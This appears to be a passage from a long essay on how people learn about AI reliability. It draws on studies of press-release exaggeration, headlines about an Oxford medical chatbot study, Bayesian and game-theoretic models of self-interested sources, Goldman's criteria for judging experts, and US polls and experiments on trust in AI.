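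These measures of tone don't show whether readers learned anything accurate about reliability. A story about deepfakes, for instance, may be negative because the software works so well. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the negative effects of AI that news outlets in 27 countries reported. Risks to society came up most often, followed by risks to legal and other rights, and the mix varied with the outlets' politics. A reader could follow such coverage closely without learning which tasks a chatbot does well.

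### Where exaggeration enters

Much of the overstatement that readers often blame on journalists is already in the press releases journalists receive. The best evidence comes from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities had issued in 2011, together with the research papers and 668 news stories. They counted three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: stronger advice to readers, stronger claims about cause from research that had found only a correlation, and claims about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of a disease, "wine causes the disease" would count as an exaggeration.

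Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows both sets of results.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
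| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| People from non-human research | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| People from non-human research | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In the first study, when a university kept to what the paper had found, more than four in five news stories did too. The second study found the same pattern for claims about cause and about non-human research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues think the measure of advice was partly to blame, because a reporter who added a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating. Both studies are observational, and press officers and reporters may be tempted to overstate the same findings, so copying probably explains much of the link but perhaps not all.

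Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases with inflated claims about cause led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues also found no clear advantage, though they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Press offices may therefore be able to exaggerate less without losing much coverage. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of releases that overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity, though the fall may have had other causes.

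These percentages may not carry over to AI, because companies often announce new models without a peer-reviewed paper that reporters could check the announcement against. But university press offices publicise AI research too, and they make the same kinds of mistake. In its release on UK news coverage, the Oxford Martin School stated that 33% of *articles* relied on industry sources, when the finding was that 33% of *sources* came from industry.

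The paper by Vicsek and colleagues was misreported more seriously. Vicsek's university announced it under the headline *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology itself* (Corvinus University of Budapest, 2026). The paper does not make that comparison. Vicsek and colleagues analysed what three newspapers printed and did not measure its effect on the development of AI. A technology site repeated the comparison in the headline of *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI’s Future* (theGeek), softening it only with the word "almost". The site's writer also copied the university's mistake of calling the *New York Times* the most critical of the three newspapers, when Vicsek and colleagues had found that it was the *Washington Post*.

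### From a medical experiment to a headline

A misleading headline does more harm when readers might act on it. In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published an Oxford-led experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios that doctors had helped to write. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a chatbot or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the language models.

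Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which AI models on their own identified the medical condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, about 56% of the time. When participants consulted the same models, the figures fell to under 35% and about 44%. The study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but that "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

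The press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), had a different emphasis. In it, members of the research team, including Mahdi, attributed the risk to the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The *New York Times* headline was *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (Rosenbluth, 2026), and 404 Media's was *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026). Science News also ran a headline about medical questions stumping the chatbots, although its article reported that they identified 95% of the conditions when they worked alone.

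The headlines had some basis. Rosenbluth reported that the chatbots sometimes gave false information and could change their advice sharply after a small change in wording. Even when tested without participants, the models recommended the wrong action more than 40% of the time. But someone who saw only the headline would probably conclude that the models do not know enough medicine, when most of the failures to identify the condition arose in the exchange between person and machine. The difference affects what a patient should do, because describing symptoms well will not help if the model lacks the knowledge.

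Rosenbluth's article was more balanced than its headline, mentioning that the models had passed medical licensing exams and outperformed doctors on hard diagnostic problems. A month later, a Malaysian newspaper reprinted the story under the same headline, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026). Reuters' headline, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026), was more accurate because it gave the comparison the researchers had made.

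None of these headlines named the models, which were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. All three dated from 2024 and were well behind the best available by the time the paper came out. As with the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, readers could easily have taken a result about older models as applying to whichever chatbot they were using.

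## What can be learned from a source with a stake in the answer

People can learn about AI from a seller's praise or a critic's complaint, even when the speaker has something to gain. How much they can learn depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. Few people do the arithmetic below when they read a headline, but it shows what a careful listener would conclude and which mistakes do the most harm.

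### How much one statement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener gives a claim before hearing a statement about it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour equal a probability of 3/4.

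A listener might start by giving the claim "this assistant is reliable for tax questions" a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The assistant's seller would call it reliable with probability 0.95 if it is, and 0.80 if it is not. The table shows what the listener should believe after hearing from this seller, or from a critic with an equally strong slant the other way.

| What the listener hears | Probability if the assistant is reliable | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
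|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller praises it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| The seller admits a failing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The critic complains | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| The critic concedes that it works | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.80 |

A listener can learn almost nothing from the seller's praise, even if the seller is honest. A seller who tests the product only on easy questions, or who badly wants it to work, will still praise a poor product most of the time. The listener can discount the praise without knowing why the seller gave it.

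A second listener thinks the seller would praise a bad assistant only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and this listener's belief that the assistant is good rises to 0.90. The two listeners differ only in how often they expect the seller to praise a bad assistant, which is why the first listener's belief barely changes and the second's rises so much.

### Admissions against interest

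The seller's admission lowers the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.20, while praise raises it only to 0.543. The admission has a larger effect because it is rarer. The listener should expect praise with probability 0.875 and an admission with probability 0.125, and the two resulting beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, must average to the starting belief (0.875 × 0.543 + 0.125 × 0.20 ≈ 0.50).

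A listener who ignores sellers keeps the same 0.5 confidence in a product whatever the seller says. That is only slightly off when the seller praises the product, but after the seller admits a flaw, it is two and a half times the confidence the evidence warrants. OpenAI made such an admission when it reported how often o3 and o4-mini hallucinated, and a reader who dismisses everything companies publish would dismiss that report too.

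Some statements only look like admissions. ChatGPT's warning about mistakes is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it is no evidence about any particular answer. A seller may also admit a small flaw to sound candid about everything else. If sellers of good and bad assistants do this equally often, the admission is no evidence about the product and no reason to believe the rest of the pitch.

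The listener also has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. Calling their own product dangerous would hurt most businesses, but it may make an AI company's product seem powerful. This is one reason people read the company warnings of 2026 so differently.

### Counting one demonstration three times

Suppose three people each report that the assistant handled their tax questions well, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply, and even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the second and third people are only passing on the first person's demonstration, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.

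"Independent" has a particular meaning here. Three honest testers will tend to agree simply because the assistant is good, and that sort of agreement is harmless. The trouble comes when they would also agree if it were bad. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works this out for two speakers, X and Y, who both endorse a claim H. Their joint likelihood ratio is

[P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

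If Y repeats everything X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by reposting 40% of X's demonstrations without trying any of them, because the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if Y tries each demonstration before sharing it, and passes it on 60% of the time when the assistant is good and 40% of the time when it is bad, Y multiplies the odds by 1.5, raising them from 2:1 to 3:1. Y adds evidence even though the demonstrations came from X, because Y had some chance of catching X's mistake.

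Much of what people hear about AI is repetition, as when thousands of accounts share one clip or several newsrooms write up one press release. Shared errors sometimes expose the copying. One technology site, for example, repeated a university's mistake about which newspaper was the most critical of AI. Repetition is harder to spot among evaluators. Two laboratories that run the same flawed benchmark have each done real work, but the flaw can affect both results, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

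### When nobody can check the claim

Unlike the seller in the tax example, whose habits are fixed, real sellers choose their words with the listener's reaction in mind, and sensible listeners know it. Economists analyse this mutual anticipation with game theory, looking for an equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side would do better by changing its own behaviour alone. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their models of direct communication fall into two families, one in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot lie and another in which they can say what they like.

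Crawford and Sobel's classic paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something that a listener does not. The sender can say anything, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it. Both sides know how far their interests differ. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

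Suppose an assistant's reliability is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The user wants to rely on the assistant exactly as much as its score warrants, and the seller wants the user to rely on it 0.1 more than that. Exact reports from the seller cannot stay credible. If users took a report of 0.5 at face value, sellers whose assistants scored 0.4 would report 0.5. Users would learn to discount the reports, and sellers would exaggerate more.

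Sellers can still be believed, though, if they say only "needs work" for scores below 0.3 and "works well" for scores above it. Users who hear "needs work" rely on the assistant at 0.15, the middle of that range, and users who hear "works well" rely on it at 0.65. A seller whose assistant scores exactly 0.3 would like reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so this seller doesn't care which message to send. Sellers with lower scores prefer "needs work" and sellers with higher scores prefer "works well", so no seller gains by misreporting. But users who hear "works well" learn only that the score is between 0.3 and 1.

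If the seller wanted only 0.05 of extra reliance, users could tell three ranges apart. At 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from the seller. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally, under further assumptions, that the closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the talk can be. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

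A precise figure about AI deserves no more weight than vague praise if nobody can check it. "98% accurate" then means only "good", which could describe a wide range of accuracy. Claims become more credible once outsiders can test them and punish false ones, as the FTC did with Workado's AI detector. The theory also suggests paying more attention to a company that depends on subscription renewals than to someone selling a one-off course, because the company loses money when a customer is disappointed.

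### When a seller can hide evidence but not fake it

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study speakers who can hide evidence but not forge it. They find that it depends mostly on the listener whether competition between such speakers brings out the truth, as people commonly suppose it does.

A sophisticated listener, who knows what evidence exists and what the speaker wants, may not need competition between sources. Suppose every AI company has run the same tax test, and scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 are equally common. If users assumed that a silent company had the average score, 60, companies with 90 or 70 would publish. Users would then infer that a silent company had scored 50 or 30, an average of 40, so companies with 50 would publish too. After that, users would know that any silent company had scored 30. Each company discloses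 to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, so users learn every score even though every company is self-interested.

An unsophisticated listener learns only what somebody shows them, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) put it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a later paper on a related problem. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between sources is not generally enough to inform such listeners. For example, if two rival companies' chatbots both invent references, neither company gains by drawing attention to the problem, so a customer could hear from both companies and never find out.

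Competition between sources works better when their interests are sufficiently opposed. A critic who wants people to stop using chatbots will publicise a fault that all chatbots share, and a company will publicise a success that the critic leaves out. Such opponents can reduce or even remove the listener's need for background knowledge and suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in many other settings listeners need both competing sources and sophisticated scepticism.

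### Why anyone would want advocates

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence already exists and that the only question is whether anyone will reveal it. But someone has to look for it first, and looking takes effort. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that this effort is a reason to give the search to people who each defend one side.

Beniers and colleagues set out the reasoning. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to expand its use of an AI assistant, cut it back or leave it unchanged. It hires an investigator but can tie the fee only to its decision, because a decision is easier to verify than the quality of evidence. If the investigator earns the fee when the firm changes course, an investigator who has found a good argument for expanding has no incentive to find one against it, because the two would cancel out and the firm would change nothing.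 A fee for changing nothing is no better, because an investigator who found no evidence would also collect it.

The firm solves the problem by hiring two advocates, one to search for reasons to expand and the other for reasons to cut back, and paying each a fee only if it chooses the option they argued for. Suppose a search costs £100 of effort and succeeds half the time. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time, so a fee of £400 just covers the effort. The firm gets both searches without overpaying for either. Courts use lawyers in a similar way, and governments let the industry minister argue for industry.

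Beniers and colleagues point out that when evidence turns up gradually, one advocate may find something early. The other can then at most return the firm to its original uncertainty, and will stop searching unless the firm pays for that too. Something similar may happen in public arguments about AI. Someone who shows that a spectacular demonstration was a fluke only restores everyone's earlier uncertainty, which is useful but rarely makes anyone famous.

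According to the theory, partisans can be useful sources because enthusiasts have a motive to find out what a new model can do, and critics to find out where it fails. A neutral observer might not bother with either.

### Where the public argument about AI departs from the theory

The argument about AI meets few of the conditions these results depend on. The public has no way to check many of the claims. Nobody can test whether using a model is like talking to a PhD-level expert, and a viewer can't rerun a demonstration if the company has since changed the model. In those cases the cheap-talk result applies rather than the more hopeful results about disclosure.

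A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Users can infer a bad result from it only if they know that the company has something to disclose. Most users don't know which benchmarks a company ran before choosing the ones in its announcement. Often nobody has measured how well a system does on a particular user's tasks, so the company has no bad result to hide.

Secret sponsorship harms honest testers too, because listeners who can't tell which sources were paid have to trust praise from all of them less. Suppose an independent tester would call the tax assistant reliable with probability 0.90 if it is and 0.20 if it is not. Praise from this tester should raise a listener's belief that the assistant is reliable from 0.5 to 0.82. But if the listener thinks a glowing post is equally likely to come from the tester or the seller, the listener has to average the tester's probabilities with the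 seller's, which are 0.95 and 0.80. The averages are 0.925 and 0.50, so the post should raise belief only to 0.65.

Finally, opposing advocates are useful to a decision-maker who hears both of them. A judge has to do so, but someone following the debate about AI may hear only enthusiasts or only critics. Beniers and colleagues' version of the theory also assumes that advocates cannot conceal what they find, whereas an enthusiast whose fifth attempt fails can choose not to post it. No one designs the rewards in this debate to bring out all the evidence, since partisans mostly gain attention, sales or standing with their own side.

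### Why the truth need not lie halfway

Someone who knows that both sides exaggerate may split the difference, which feels fair but is a poor way to estimate. Suppose an enthusiast puts the assistant's error rate on tax questions at 2% and a critic puts it at 30%. The midpoint is 16%. If the critic now says 50%, the midpoint moves to 26%, although nobody has tested anything. Splitting the difference favours whoever exaggerates more, and it gives partisans who expect it a reason to make more extreme claims.

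Partisans' errors lean in predictable directions, but an enthusiast's error need not be the same size as a critic's, so the two may not cancel out when averaged. Averaging works well when two people measure the same thing honestly and their errors are unrelated and as likely to be high as low. The average is then usually closer to the truth than a typical single measurement.

Sources on opposite sides may be measuring different things. If an enthusiast quotes a system's accuracy on summaries and a critic quotes its accuracy on references, both figures can be correct, but the midpoint between them is wrong for both tasks.

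Under Bayes' rule, the disagreement is no reason to move to the middle, because the seller and the critic each said what they would probably have said anyway. In the table above, the seller's praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80 and the critic's complaint has one of 0.80/0.95. If the two are independent in the sense described earlier, these ratios multiply to exactly 1. A listener who hears both should therefore keep their starting estimate, whether it was 0.5 or, with good grounds, 0.9.

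### Choosing between rival experts

Hardwig thought that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no rational way to pick a side. Goldman is more hopeful, arguing that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges rate the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. He is looking for grounds to give one expert more credence, which is easier than showing that one is right.

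Suppose the head of a software company says its assistant is reliable for tax questions, and an accounting professor who has written a book against AI says it is not.

Goldman divides the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can assess, and exoteric ones, which outsiders can check. A claim about how training affects the way a model applies rules is esoteric. A claim that the company's test included questions from self-employed people is exoteric, because a customer could look it up. Lawsen's objection to the Apple paper on AI reasoning was fairly exoteric, because a patient reader who doesn't know how a language model works can still see that some of the puzzles had no solution.

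Even when the arguments are too technical for a non-expert to judge, how each side responds to the other may help. If the professor rebuts each of the company's arguments and the company never answers the professor's, that is some sign that the professor knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and admits that it is easy to misjudge. Quick, smooth answers may come from expertise or just from coaching, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that manner is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it. AI companies employ communications staff, and anybody can now have a chatbot draft a polished rebuttal in seconds. An objection may also go unanswered because it is too weak to deserve a reply.

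Agreement from other experts counts to the extent that they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people may treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same few colleagues. His reply seems right for AI, where researchers share benchmarks and read one another's posts within hours. He does accept that a novice may be able to go by the numbers when nearly all the other experts are on one side.

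What the experts agree about also matters. The signers of the statement against Anthropic agreed about the company's conduct, and a taxpayer can't learn anything about Claude's arithmetic from that.

A degree or professional licence shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, and they are just as unreliable if the established experts are wrong. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials were common but there was much less evidence of skill.

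In the tax dispute, it also isn't obvious which credential to look for. The company's engineers know about language models, and the professor knows about tax. But measuring how often the assistant gets tax questions right takes skill in designing and grading tests, which neither a computer science degree nor an accounting degree guarantees. A fair test would probably need both kinds of specialist.

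**Interests and biases.** Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead more than one who does. He cites Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they already have reason to think are good value.

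This kind of evidence is relatively easy for outsiders to get, but it helps only when one side's stake is clearly greater, and here the company has sales to protect while the professor has a book to defend. Goldman worries more about biases that run through a whole field, because outsiders will find them harder to see and every expert they consult for a second opinion may share them. His example is researchers who habitually oversell their evidence to attract funding. That could affect both sides of the AI argument, because work on AI's abilities and work on its dangers both attract more money when AI seems important.

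Goldman thinks a source's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can check a track record even when they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a question can be esoteric (beyond a layperson's ability to check) at one time and exoteric (within it) later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, if the professor names in January the deductions that the assistant will get wrong, customers may be able to tell whether the professor was right by the summer, when the tax office has replied.

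Such successes are impressive when there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely. Goldman mentions a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Predictions about AI are often cruder, such as "chatbots will be able to do this by next year" or "they never will". If 1,000 commentators answered five such questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right by chance. Someone who always forecasts rapid progress will also have done well lately, even if they can't say which tasks a given model will fail. Correct forecasts about particular tasks are therefore better evidence than a general reputation for being right about AI.

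Goldman concedes that laypeople will only occasionally know experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to investigate a witness. Readers of the AI debate are somewhat better placed, because most commentators have published years of dated posts and articles.

### Whether novices can use these criteria

Journalists face much the same problem as their readers. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism's growing problem with expertise* reports that they usually cannot assess technical claims directly, and that they rely on cues such as credentials, scientific consensus, conflicts of interest and performance in debate, which they find difficult to apply. These are close to four of Goldman's five cues, with track records missing.

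*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises a deeper objection. It accepts that criteria like Goldman's are useful for choosing experts, but argues that laypeople would need real expertise to use them well enough to escape scepticism about expert testimony. The paper compares the attempt to epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field pass judgment in another. The tax dispute partly supports this argument. A customer cannot tell whether the company's silence is damaging without knowing whether the professor's objection was any good, or whether two evaluations are independent without knowing where their test questions came from.

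The objection is strong against non-experts who want to find out which expert is right, but weaker against those who only need to decide what to do. Suppose that skipping the accountant would save a customer £200 if the assistant is reliable, and would cost £2,000 on average if it is not. Skipping the accountant makes sense only if the customer's belief that the assistant is reliable is above 2,000/2,200, or about 0.91. Even three independent recommendations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raised belief only from 0.5 to 0.89, which is still too low. The customer should therefore pay for the accountant whether they lean towards the company or the professor, and can decide this without working out who is right.

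## Whom people believe about AI and how one-sided messages change their views

Most Americans say they distrust the people who run AI companies, but someone can distrust a speaker and still absorb the message. In one large experiment, a single paragraph about AI changed readers' opinions substantially, and by about the same amount whether it came from a scientist or a journalist.

### Confidence in the people who run AI companies

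In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of US adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). The question covered technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of social networks.

In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2% had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none. The answers had hardly changed since August 2024.

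Other polls also found distrust of AI companies and their executives. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) describes a CNN poll from May 2026 in which 69% trusted the companies developing AI tools only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives listed, at 35%, while 69% distrusted Sam Altman and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir. Most Britons also think badly of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though they think much worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

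Nearly all of these questions are about conduct. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which it asked Americans in November, is broader, but respondents have to decide for themselves what the leaders of major AI companies are supposed to be trustworthy about. In Everett and colleagues' terms, the polls mostly measure moral trust. They don't cover whether people would believe a company's published error rate, and the answer to that could well be different. Someone who thinks Altman is reckless may still accept OpenAI's figures, or may never have connected the two. The polls show that many people have a motive to discount what AI companies say, but not whether or how much they do.

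### How the parties changed places

Party loyalty has begun to affect some of these answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party with little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively, and that companies will develop and use it responsibly. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

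| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely to. The change among all adults was only 5 points, so the national figure alone doesn't show this reversal.

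One explanation is that people take cues from politicians they support. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, summarises this theory, which comes from the political scientist John Zaller. In this theory, most people rely on political leaders and the media instead of working through complicated issues themselves. Leaders and the media tend to have more influence when an issue is complex and when people know little about politics. AI regulation is complex, and people had political cues to follow. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that the order made each political faction's position clearer.

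But the question about government is a poor test of the theory because, as Guskin and Schreier point out, a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Even if their views of AI stayed the same, Democrats could reasonably lose confidence in the regulator when a president they distrusted took over, and Republicans could gain some.

The question about companies is a better test, since voters did not replace the companies. On that question, the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. In a poll of corporate reputations reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Trump's support for the industry may have reassured Republicans and put Democrats off. Or Democrats may have been reacting to what the companies did, or to warnings about jobs.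 In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of Anthropic differed by only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If people simply followed party cues, Democrats should have liked it much more than Republicans did. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Some respondents may not have followed the dispute, though, and in Pew's February survey only 6% of adults used Claude.

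### The same paragraph from a scientist and a journalist

To test whether the speaker affects how much a message changes people's minds, researchers have to keep the message the same and vary who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, but their subject was AI's effect on the environment, not its reliability.

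Each participant was randomly assigned to read one of four short texts or nothing. The positive message explained that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The negative message warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland, and that AI's total use could come to rival that of the Netherlands or Sweden. Each message came in two versions with nearly the same wording, one crediting a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article. Both versions linked to a real source.

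Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who had read nothing gave it an average of 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points, to about 29, and the negative text, which was one paragraph long, lowered it by 29.4, to about -21.

The messenger made almost no difference. The positive text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one outcome in the study, how much the positive text increased people's preference for a fridge with AI.

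The study by Brodeur and colleagues does not show that people ignore who is speaking, because both messengers were respectable and neither was selling anything or campaigning. The news articles also reported scientists' work, so a careful reader would have given the two versions about the same weight. To test whether readers trust a message less when its source has a stake in the issue, a study would need to attribute the same paragraph to messengers such as Google and an environmental campaign group, which this one did not do.

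The subject, AI's electricity use, may also have made people easier to persuade. Hardly anyone has first-hand experience of how much electricity AI uses, whereas people who use chatbots have seen some right and wrong answers. They would weigh a paragraph about error rates against what they had seen. Participants answered in the same survey, just after reading, so the results cannot show how long the changes lasted.

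All four versions made participants feel slightly less informed about AI and the environment, lowering their ratings of their own knowledge by about 4 to 5 points on a scale from "not at all informed" to "very informed". Brodeur and colleagues suggest that many had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save. Participants still changed their minds after reading one side, even though they felt less informed.

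### When a message affects opinions on other subjects

The negative text also changed opinions about things it had not mentioned. The table shows the average change compared with people who read nothing, on scales from -100 to 100.

| What participants rated | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | -10.5 |
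| Their own future use of chatbots | -0.6 (could be chance) | -9.3 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | -4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for heating and cooling systems with AI | +15.4 | -6.3 |

Readers of the negative text became gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, while readers of the positive text did not become more hopeful. The two texts differed in scope, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, so this result may not mean that bad news about AI affects views beyond its subject more than good news does. The positive text was about efficient buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, so it unsurprisingly did more to put people off chatbots. The positive text also affected views beyond its subject in one respect, as its readers' stated likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription was 8 points higher.

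If the same thing happens with reliability, people may trust a chatbot's summaries less after reading about its power consumption, even though that has no bearing on the summaries' accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about accuracy, so their results only suggest that this could happen.

Readers distinguish between some uses of AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, analysed answers from 1,491 Americans who each read three short items, on language, medicine and personal relationships. A randomly chosen half read about AI, including GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer in images and the companion chatbot Replika. The others read about science without AI, including how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer and the brain chemistry of love. After each item, participants rated how much they trusted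 the advance, based on the information they had been given.

People trusted the AI items less in all three fields, but the gap varied widely, from 0.23 standard deviations in medicine to 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) People were least wary of AI in medicine, where mistakes can do the most harm.

Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment could not show that news about AI "decreases trust", as they say it does. They had no comparison group that read nothing, so reading about the cancer program may have raised people's trust in it. The paired items also differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the pair on relationships, one item described a chatbot girlfriend, which some people find disturbing, and the other described research on hormones, including oxytocin. A reader might trust the oxytocin research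 more without having any general view about AI.

### Alarming and exaggerated news

A one-sided story can also change what people think of those who report it. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2023 experiment in which 658 people in the Netherlands read a short news article. Five versions covered generative AI and its potential for spreading false information: one was alarmist, one stressed what society could lose, one stressed what it could gain, one played down the threat and one was neutral. A comparison group read about older workers.

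The alarmist article lowered trust in journalism by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and the article about losses lowered it by 0.35. The other three versions had no clear effect. The researchers had expected the gloomy articles to make people less sure what was real and so drive them towards professional journalism. But readers did not become less certain when judging whether four captioned pictures, two of them made by AI, were real, and they did not plan to follow the news more.

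Each version had only about 110 readers, and two other measures of attitudes to journalism, scepticism and cynicism, did not change. If the finding holds up, newspapers that warn readers about AI may be damaging their own reputation as well as AI's. Dobber and colleagues think the articles may have made readers suspicious of information in general, including the news.

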